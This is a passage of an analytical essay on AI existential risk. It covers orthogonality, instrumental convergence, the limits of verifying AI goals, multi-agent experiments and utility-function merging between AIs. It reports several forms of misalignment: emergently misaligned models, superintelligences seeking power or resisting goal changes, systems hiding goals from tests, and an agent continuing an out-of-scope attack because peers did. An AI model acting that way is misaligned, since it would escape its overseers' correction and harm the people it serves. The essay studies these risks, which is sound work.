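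*Aligned to whom?*, another page on the book's website, claims that nobody can currently get any particular goal into an AI. The argument needs only a weaker claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks only whether designers could be very confident, before deploying an agent, that training had removed an unwanted tendency. He thinks it is unclear whether that confidence will be hard to achieve.

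Some recent evidence suggests that narrow training can change a model's broader behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the change depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. Designers might be able to use this if good conduct spreads as widely as bad conduct does, but they would have to notice everything their examples implied.

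Anthropic has published more encouraging results. In August 2026, it reported that automated researchers, AI systems that do research, had mitigated all ten failures they targeted. In its September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, it rated the risk from misalignment as low. Both are the company's findings about its own work. The August result suggests that developers can reduce a failure once they have identified it, but it is much weaker evidence about failures nobody has found.

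This evidence does not show what a model's final goal is, and present models may not have one in the sense that the pi machine does. Designers can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which counts against the claim that they have no influence over what their systems pursue. But the argument requires only that they cannot do so reliably, which is still the case.

Yudkowsky and Soares give good behaviour little weight as evidence because, they argue, an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that would not last once it was smarter and had more options. They may be right, but their view is hard to test on today's models, because they expect good behaviour now even if disaster comes later. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the title of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's (2025) reply to the book, expresses a similar complaint.

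Designers could give a machine the fixed goal of finding out what people value and acting on it, instead of writing out every human value themselves. Petersen describes Bostrom's example of a machine that has to realise the values written in an envelope. The machine keeps this goal as its beliefs about the contents change, and it has little reason to hurt anyone while it is learning, because doing so would probably conflict with those values. Training by reward does not obviously produce such a machine. A system rewarded when its camera shows a pile of paperclips could earn the reward by taping a photograph of paperclips over the lens.

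Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a goal like the one in the envelope makes the problem easier in principle, but call it a pipe dream for systems that developers grow through training and do not understand. They also think corrigibility matters more.

### Are trained goals random?

The orthogonality thesis supports only the claim that an intelligent machine could have a hostile goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that writers on AI risk move from this claim to the claim that the machine probably would have one. The pi machine and the paperclip maximiser can also leave the impression that a superintelligence's goal would be drawn at random from all possible goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, calls it a fair concern that a machine trained for some task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of countless other things, but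 he sets the concern aside for the sake of argument.

The objection succeeds against arguments based on the sheer number of possible goals. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for useful work, so goals connected with people must be much more likely than a goal such as counting sand.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require goals to be chosen at random, though. Sucralose tastes much like sugar, and a goal could resemble the intended one in the same way, matching it in every situation that came up in training but departing from it elsewhere. The evidence on present models does not settle how far a superintelligence's goal would miss the intended one, or how much harm a near miss would do.

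### How strongly do most goals favour power?

Gallow also challenges the claim about resources. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he does not try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, power could be useful to a machine without being worth the effort of getting it.

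Some people reply that the trouble would be slight for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent does not want, so nobody can say that the drawbacks are small without assuming something about what the superintelligence wants. This is true of some drawbacks, but Gallow's own list includes the chance of failure, which greater ability does reduce.

He then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires, and asks which choices she would make if she were perfectly rational. He finds that she would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires and allow her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concludes that the biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

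A small example shows how the bias towards later choices works. Suppose Sia can turn left, which leads to outcome A, or right, where she can choose between B and C. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she turns right with a probability of two thirds. If the path on the right led to 999 outcomes, the probability would be 99.9%. Gallow warns that having more choices later is not the same as surviving or acquiring power, though they may coincide in particular decisions.

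Tarsney gives this kind of result more weight. He agrees that power is often a poor guide to what an agent will do. If the left path led to a choice between A and B and the right path to a choice between C and D, neither would give Sia more power in any sense that held for most goals. But he argues that predicting that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. With that much power, it could bring about almost any outcome, so almost any goal would favour taking the chance. A superintelligence is the agent most likely to be in that position.

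The argument also has to show how much power a machine would seek. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people pursue some money, far fewer rob banks, and very few seek permanent control over humanity. Fear of failure is part of the reason, but most people also find world domination unappealing. An indifferent machine would lack that distaste, but it might still have a goal that world domination would not serve. Gallow gives the example of a superintelligent AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so gathering resources would just delay it. The convergence thesis is therefore most convincing for goals that an agent can always achieve more fully, like computing digits of pi.

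Whether a superintelligence would resist changes to its goals is a separate question. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a rational superintelligence might let its designers give it a new goal. Gallow, however, finds a bias towards keeping one's desires even when those desires are random.

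### Would a superintelligence correct its own goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Its defenders mean general intelligence like ours, only greater, when they predict that a superintelligence would escape human control. They mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, when they say that intelligence can go with any goal. But an agent with general intelligence could also reflect on its ends, as people do.

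Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the argument suppose that the program could realise that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, which would require it to think about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they consider any distinction between the two thoughts arbitrary. They accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

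Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the program could certainly consider the thought but would probably reject it. A paperclip maximiser might wonder whether it should protect ecosystems instead, but it would compare the two goals by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips, so it would usually keep its current goal. He adds that greater intelligence doesn't make every thought easier to accept. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

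This answers Müller and Cannon if the machine has one fixed goal by which it judges everything. Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular, since he assumes that such stable goals are possible. Humans don't seem to have them. A system trained on human writing might also have a loose collection of aims, and reflection could then change what it pursued, for better or worse.

Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, offers another route to a benign superintelligence. Häggström explains that any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover these truths, and that knowing them would have to compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Bostrom adds that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand them fully.

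The moral truth might not favour humans either. If pleasure were the only good, a superintelligence that acted on that truth would have reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström credits an intermediate possibility to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A machine that revised its goals might settle on one of several stable sets of goals, depending on the goals it started with. Designers could not then choose any goal they liked, but they could make some errors and still get a good outcome, provided that the machine's initial goals were close enough to a good stable set.

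Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues, without relying on moral facts, that a superintelligence would be ethical. He starts from the point that even a goal like maximising paperclips is hard to specify. The designers would have to say whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if nobody could ever use it. Since they cannot settle every such question in advance, the machine must learn what its goal is. To learn a final goal, it needs some standard for judging candidates, but if that standard were another goal, that other goal would be the real final one. Petersen suggests that coherence among all the machine's beliefs and aims could serve as the standard instead.

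A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. Because software can copy and divide itself, it will find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on its aims. Petersen argues that the same holds between the machine and its designers, since it is their successor, so it should consider what they were trying to achieve when it works out its goal. If they built it to make paperclips, they wanted paperclips that people could use, which rules out turning people into paperclips. The designers also have no sharp boundary from other humans. On this argument, the machine ends up making its goals cohere with everyone's.

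The argument's weakest step is from the machine's future to its past. A machine could learn exactly what its designers wanted and treat it merely as information about them, much as people understand that evolution favoured having children and still use contraception. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because the conclusion requires several claims to be true. He also concedes that his argument would not apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making objects of one precise size and alloy. In his 2020 paper, he says the argument offers little comfort.

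### How merging and collective organisation change the argument

The orthogonality thesis applies to a merged superintelligence much as it does to any other machine. If a single system can have almost any goal, so can one formed from several earlier systems.

Installing the right goal is harder because a team that succeeded with its own AI could later lose control of the result. Häggström tells a story in which a stronger AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its code. The stronger AI offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser adopts its goal and joins forces with it. It threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser calculates that accepting would lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

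A machine that cared about people could give in to a similar threat for their sake, and stop caring about them. Häggström notes that this scenario may not apply to an agent that follows functional decision theory, which was developed partly to resist such blackmail. Such a change would also not always be bad for humans, since the stronger AI might have the better goal.

Merging could also reduce the indifference. If one of the original systems valued human welfare and the merged system kept part of that system's goal, it would give human welfare a small positive weight. This might be enough to preserve a great deal of human welfare, but only if welfare had diminishing returns in the merged system's calculations and the system had the right idea of what welfare is.

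The reasons to seek power look stronger after a merger. Bostrom notes that an agent with equally powerful rivals may find the resources already taken, and that uncertainty about rivals complicates its reasons to expand in ways nobody fully understands. A merger removes some of those rivals, and if it removed all of them, the new system would have the near-absolute power that makes Tarsney's prediction most reliable.

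For a collective whose members remain separate, the argument depends on whether the group is an agent. A group can behave as though it had one open-ended goal even if no member has that goal, as in Jørgensen and colleagues' actor-critic example. Such a group has the same reasons as a single machine to gather resources and protect itself. Designers who checked only the members would not know whether the group was indifferent to people.

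If the collective has no goal of its own, the convergence thesis does not apply to the group. Its members may still seek resources, and a swarm that runs on thousands of machines may be hard to shut down even if it has no wish to survive. The ferry disaster in List's example resulted from carelessness throughout the company. A collective superintelligence could do far greater damage in the same way, without a final goal that anyone could have inspected beforehand.

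## The argument that its goals could not be foreseen

Designers who knew in advance that a merged or collective system would be indifferent to people could refuse to build it, or keep its parts separate. Many writers on AI risk doubt that they could know, because a superintelligence would be unpredictable. People who call it unpredictable may be making any of four claims:

- Nobody can predict its actions.
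- Nobody can predict its goals.
- No general procedure can verify what it will do or pursue.
- A group behaves in ways that its members, tested separately, do not reveal.

These claims rest on different arguments. The one about actions is well supported, but it implies little about goals.

### Knowing who will win without knowing the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out everything such a character would do, an author would have to be as clever as the character.

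*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, an AI alignment website to which Yudkowsky contributed, applies the point to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play just as well by making the same moves, so to build a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up predicting its every move. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves.

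The same entry has a thought experiment about how much it helps to know the aim. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to do much better. She concludes that a move she thought unlikely is probably stronger than she realized if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

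Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's point into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the machine, but by definition nobody is. At most, this rules out perfect prediction. A weak player can often predict a grandmaster's next move, for instance when only one move saves the queen, and still lose every game. Another difficulty, raised in a comment under Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, is that a person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and get every move right without being any good at chess.

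Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts could do better than chance. His claim is about the machine's actions, which he thinks we could not predict precisely even if we knew its final goals. The proof therefore gives no reason to think the goals themselves are unknowable.

### From actions to goals

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Developers train today's models instead, so they cannot know the models' goals in the same way. This is a good reason to doubt that they could foresee a superintelligence's goals, but it has little to do with superintelligence. GPT-4o was far from superintelligent, yet fine-tuning it on insecure code gave it tendencies that the fine-tuning examples never mentioned. If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can infer almost nothing about a system's final goal from how intelligent it is.

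Yampolskiy quotes a more optimistic comment that Bostrom made on Vinge's work. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could predict the future in outline. People will build the first superintelligence, so they can influence its values. Bostrom suggested that forecasters might need to consider only a fairly small number of hypotheses, one for each value that influential people were likely to hold at the time. His approach works only if designers can pass their values on to the system. A merger would also multiply the hypotheses. If each of two AIs might have any of ten goals, there are a hundred combinations, and the merged system could weight the two goals in each combination in countless ways.

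Two AIs that designed a joint successor more intelligent than themselves would face their own prediction problem, because they would have to approve its design without knowing exactly what it would do. They would therefore have a strong reason to give it a goal that both could check. The merged system's goal might then be more legible than either predecessor's, though not necessarily to humans.

But knowing a superintelligence's goal would not make its actions harmless. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not upset the board. A superintelligence that acted in the world would not be confined to a board. Designers could correctly predict that it would cure a disease and still fail to foresee what it would do to people while doing so.

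### Why no procedure can check every program

The theory of computation limits what designers can prove about the goals a system will pursue before they switch it on. The argument starts with the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

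Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, use this result to show that no procedure can identify every harmful program. Their proof has five steps:

1. Take any program *T* and input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then performs some action that harms people.
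3. If *T* halts, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
4. A procedure that could always tell whether a program harms people would therefore reveal whether *T* halts.
5. No procedure can do that for every *T* and *I*, so no procedure can detect harm in every program.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general and covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a short proof that uses much the same method. Suppose that one program has the property and that a program which never produces any output lacks it. (If the silent program has the property, the roles are swapped.) A combined program waits for *T* to halt and then runs the first program. It has the property if *T* halts and lacks it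 if *T* runs forever, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem.

If having a goal means producing certain outputs in response to certain inputs, then Rice's theorem applies to goals. The theorem does not apply to facts about how a program is written or runs. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on a particular input, which anyone can check by running it for seven steps. Similarly, designers can check that every agent in a swarm has a file containing the goal they wrote, but they have no method that works for all programs to check whether the agents act on it.

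### Can designers choose programs they can check?

These theorems concern arbitrary programs, but many particular programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints the date and stops. HaltHarm is hard to judge only because somebody attached a harmful action to a problem that may have no known answer.

Alfonseca and colleagues compare the task with finding "busy beavers", small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they halt. No procedure can identify all of them. In 2016, nobody knew whether any program with five internal states could beat the best candidate, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that no program of that size runs longer before halting. People can therefore solve the particular case they care about even when the general problem is undecidable.

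The theorems also assume that the checker must give a correct yes or no for every program. A more cautious checker could approve only programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve one that broke its safety specification. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that, because nobody can verify an arbitrary model, the architecture should guarantee alignment, including a guarantee that the system always halts.

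Alfonseca and colleagues think this approach is useless for superintelligence. They argue that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The first point is weak, since a particular program can be simple enough to check even if its language can express any computation. The second is much stronger, because designers who want to prove that a system will not harm people need a mathematical description of people and of whatever might happen to them. Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, would combine such a description, called a world model, with a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, replies that its guarantees hold only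 if the model and the specification are right.

A trained network performs a limited number of operations for each output and then stops, so checking it is possible in principle but may take far too long. Großmann reports that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of network is NP-complete. As far as anyone knows, this means the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Verification is harder still for one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models.

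An agent also runs its network repeatedly, feeding earlier outputs back in as inputs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that a network only four units wide can carry out any computation when run in such a loop, so questions about what the loop will eventually do can be undecidable. The proof uses specially constructed networks and does not show that trained agents are impossible to check. But designers cannot assume that they can check an agent's behavior over many steps just because they can check each step.

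Großmann accepts that designers may be able to verify narrow properties of restricted systems. If they wanted a program they could check for a general goal such as "acts in people's interests", they would probably have to give up present training methods, and perhaps much of the capability those methods produce.

The difficulty is greater for a group whose membership changes. A proof about ten agents does not cover the group after an eleventh joins, because the combination is a new program. Designers could try to prove that any number of agents will behave acceptably together if each obeys certain rules, and then admit only agents they have shown to obey those rules. They would need to control admission, and the agents would need to be simple enough to check. A company that runs its own swarm controls admission, but its agents are too complex to check. A market open to agents from many companies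 may meet neither condition.

### The same four agents in a different order

Designers who cannot prove how a group will behave might test its members instead. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, show what such tests can miss. They invented 5,760 loan applications by combining every value of six features, including credit score, income, age and visa status. Four AI agents with fixed instructions judged each application, playing a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Within each run, all four used the same model. They acted in sequence, each reading everything the earlier agents had written, and the last made the decision.

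Four agents can act in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The researchers tried all 24 with two models and eight with a third, and changed nothing else. The share of applications that the group approved varied widely:

| Model | Orders tried | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
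| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

The gap is 59 percentage points for the small model and more than 21 for each of the large ones. When each role judged the applications alone, the approval rates were much closer together, so someone who had tested the four agents separately would not have expected gaps this large.

Changing the order of the agents changes who makes the final decision as well as who speaks first, so part of the effect may come from giving the decision to a different role. That is less likely for the large models, whose agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time. The exact numbers are also somewhat uncertain, because they come from the appendix and the main text gives narrower ranges. The table shows a much smaller gap for larger models, although Bajaj and colleagues argue that order matters more with them. Their better evidence for this claim is that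 agents built on large models almost never corrected an earlier agent's mistake, while agents built on small models corrected about 20% of such mistakes.

The effect of order disappeared when the agents judged independently and another agent weighed their verdicts. But the small model then approved 98.3% of all applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. The large Llama model still distinguished between applicants, approving about 75% of the weakest and 90% of the strongest.

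The experiment supports the claim that a group's behaviour cannot be predicted from its members alone. A designer can still learn roughly what the group will do by testing it as a whole in every order, and some patterns are regular, such as lower approval rates when the risk manager goes first. But testing every order soon becomes impossible as groups grow, since ten agents can act in 3,628,800 orders, and a swarm has no fixed order. The study also measured decisions about loans, and a group can approve more or fewer loans without its goal changing.

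Agents may also behave differently because of what they see others do. Großmann quotes an agent from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued, noting "task impossible, peers doing it". If tested alone, it would have had no peers to follow. Großmann also cites the loan study and an experiment in which AI organisations did worse on ethical criteria than single agents, but concedes that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

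### Is there a goal to foresee?

If a system fails in random ways, there may be no goal behind its failures for designers to discover.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of AI models into two parts. Bias is the consistent part, and variance is the part that changes when the model attempts the same task again:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a system should set a heater to 20 degrees. If it always chooses 25, its average squared error is 25 and all of it comes from bias. If it chooses 15 half the time and 25 the other half, the error is again 25, but the average setting is correct and all the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. Consistently pursuing a wrong goal would appear as bias.

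Hägele and colleagues gave models science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance, even among attempts at the same question. Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, larger versions were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable goal.

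In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argues that an AI could be dangerously competent even if variance made up a high share of its error. A superintelligence that almost never made mistakes, and made only random ones, would have an error-incoherence close to 1, yet it could pursue a goal extremely well. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent. In a reply, the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, so the link between longer reasoning and incoherence might come from the questions and not the models.

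A model's answers may also vary because the question is unclear or the model has no preference between the options. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) used questions where indifference was less likely and let models state that they had no preference. Frontier models then scored as highly coherent. Models fine-tuned on narrow data, including the kind that researchers use to study emergent misalignment, contradicted themselves badly. The insecure-code experiment is therefore weaker evidence of what a system with a settled bad goal would be like.

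Hägele and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about accidents in present systems than about the goals of a superintelligence. Whether failures are consistent or incoherent still affects how well designers can predict them. A consistent wrong goal produces similar failures repeatedly, so designers have a fair chance of finding it in tests, unless the system recognises the tests and hides the goal. If failures are incoherent, designers may learn how often accidents happen but not what the next one will be.

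A collective could also be more coherent than its members. When Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Suppose each agent has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, so that 90% of its error is random. If 32 such agents average their judgments and their random errors are independent, the variance falls to about 0.28, or 22% of the error. Most of the remaining error comes from the bias they share. A bias too small to notice in any one agent could therefore make the group err in a predictable way, but designers would see this only if they tested the group.

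### How good a forecast would have to be

Designers do not need to predict a superintelligence's every action, or even its exact goal. Forecasting a range of goals would be enough if every goal in the range were acceptable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that two parties can be aligned without having identical goals. Coarse forecasts can also succeed where detailed ones fail. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computer worlds whose details nobody can predict without running them. In some of these worlds, the large-scale patterns can still be predicted.

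For present AI systems, even coarse forecasts can go wrong. Earlier evidence from people and AI agents had suggested that agents trading in a simulated market would behave worse over the year. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) instead found that the odds of misaligned communication fell by about 10% every 30 simulated days, which over a year would leave them at roughly a quarter of their starting level. The researchers could not establish why. Averages can also hide rare disasters. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which AI models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered.

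The accuracy a forecast needs depends on how often the system acts and whether its failures can be undone. If 10,000 agents each make 1,000 decisions and one decision in a million goes badly wrong, designers should expect ten bad decisions. That rate may be tolerable if they can reverse those decisions and retrain the agents. If a single failure could be permanent, the forecast must be far more accurate, and testing cannot easily establish that accuracy. By a standard statistical rule, a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore requires about three million trials without a failure, all under conditions like those the system will face in use.

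Developers can run millions of trials on a single agent but far fewer on a large swarm, and the swarm trials are less informative if its membership keeps changing. A merger of the most powerful systems might happen only once. Designers could rehearse it with weaker systems, but they would have to assume that the stronger ones would combine their goals in the same way.

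## What goals result when AIs merge by combining their utility functions

If two AIs built a successor together, they might give it a weighted average of their utility functions. Somebody would have to choose the weights, but designers who knew the weights and the AIs' goals could work out what the successor would pursue. The average works well when the AIs agree about the facts, but it can fail when they disagree.

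### Why AIs might merge instead of trading

In *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, the losses from managers and employees serving their own interests instead of the firm's.

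Dai argued that two AIs could avoid continuing agency costs by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no private interests to supervise, because the agreed goal would be its only goal. The original AIs would need to check it only once, while building it.

Dai thought this check would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI runs. An existing AI could show a rival one program and hide the one it really runs. When two AIs build a new machine together, both can watch the whole construction, so neither has to trust the other's account of what goes into it.

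A merged AI would have the same reason to merge with the next AI it met. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton (a single agent with no rivals) whose goal would be a weighted average of all the original goals. He also considered minds that could not merge but could rewrite themselves. These minds could all adopt one combined goal if, for example, a trusted third party checked that each had done so. That process might stop when only two groups remained, because there would be no third party left to check.

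### Harsanyi's theorem

The weighted average comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Pivato and Tchouante-Ngamo (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call it the foundational result in the study of collective decisions that are both rational and democratic. It concerns Pareto-optimal policies, those that nobody can improve for one party without making them worse for another. If two parties agree about the probabilities, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of

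*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

for some fixed weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that are not negative and add up to 1.

The reason can be seen on a graph where each policy is a point, with one party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. If the new AI can choose between two policies at random, it can also reach every point on the line between their points, so the available points form a shape without dents. At any point on the upper right edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

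Philosophers use the theorem to argue about morality. According to *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, anyone who focuses on giving others what benefits them is naturally led to something like utilitarianism, with several controversial implications. Two AIs would need no moral reason to accept the formula, because if their agreement were not Pareto-optimal, at least one of them could do better without making the other worse off.

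The theorem does not specify the weights, and even "equal weights" has no clear meaning without a common scale. Treutlein explains on the EA Forum that an agent's preferences determine its utility function only up to changes of scale. An AI that multiplied all its utilities by 1,000 would behave as before, but its goal would count a thousand times as much in an equally weighted sum. The parent AIs would therefore first have to agree on a scale. They could set each one's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, or give both utility functions the same variance. These methods can lead to different merged goals.

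### Two mergers that a weighted average would prevent

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) pointed out that rational AIs would sometimes refuse the merger he had proposed earlier. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes the item it wants, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if they fought a destructive war or took 50% each, so they have a reason to cooperate.

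Suppose also that a merged AI would have an 80% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and a 78% chance of reaching the staple target. With weights of one half, its expected utility is 0.40 if it pursues the paperclip target, 0.39 if it pursues the staple target, and 0.395 if it tosses a coin, so it will always make paperclips. The staple AI can work this out beforehand, so it refuses to merge.

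The staple AI would agree only if it got a nearly even chance. But an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, because the toss's expected utility lies between theirs. The parents could adjust the weights so that the merged AI valued paperclips and staples exactly equally, but it would then be indifferent between tossing a coin and simply choosing one, and the slightest change in its estimates would lead it to choose without a toss. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the usual standard might agree to merge only if the merged AI is not rational by that standard.

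Randomising at the start avoids this problem. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) assumes that a jointly built machine can first pick between policies at random and then follow the chosen one permanently. An even draw would give the paperclip AI a 40% chance of success and the staple AI a 39% chance. The parents would have to hand over their assets before the draw, since the loser would have a strong reason to back out afterwards. Even designers who knew everything about both parents could not predict whether the merged system would aim to make paperclips or staples.

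In Dai's other example, the AIs disagree about a fact. They find an alien artefact that looks like a safe, and each attempt at the combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they believe in different combinations. An AI acting alone expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from an attempt, so it makes one. If the AIs merge and average their beliefs, the new AI gives each combination a probability of about 0.45. An attempt is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, less than 2, so the merged AI doesn't try either combination.

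The parents decide whether to merge, and each judges the merger by its own beliefs. Both refuse because each expects to lose 0.7. An outsider might still side with the merged AI, because at most one of the combinations can be right.

### Weights that change with the evidence

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what a jointly owned AI should do when its owners disagree about the facts. In their main example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

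Suppose Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30, and no cake at 0. An even split gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that they tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. If Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is *w* and Bob's is 1 − *w*, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*w*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *w*). Whatever the colour, Alice gets everything if *w* is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if it is below 1/3, and they share if it is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one of the owners would still expect at most 20.

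Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal robot has to judge each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs. It also has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that the owner assigned to what the robot has observed. At each step, it picks the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(*o*) × E₁[*U*₁ | *a*] + *w*₂ × P₂(*o*) × E₂[*U*₂ | *a*]

where *o* is everything it has observed so far, and P₁, E₁, P₂ and E₂ are the two owners' probabilities and expectations.

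Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so the weights become 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20, so she gets it, as the bet requires. After three red cakes, if Alice and Bob gave the same probabilities each time, the weights are 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1. If Alice and Bob had held the same beliefs as each other, their weights would have stayed equal, which is Harsanyi's case.

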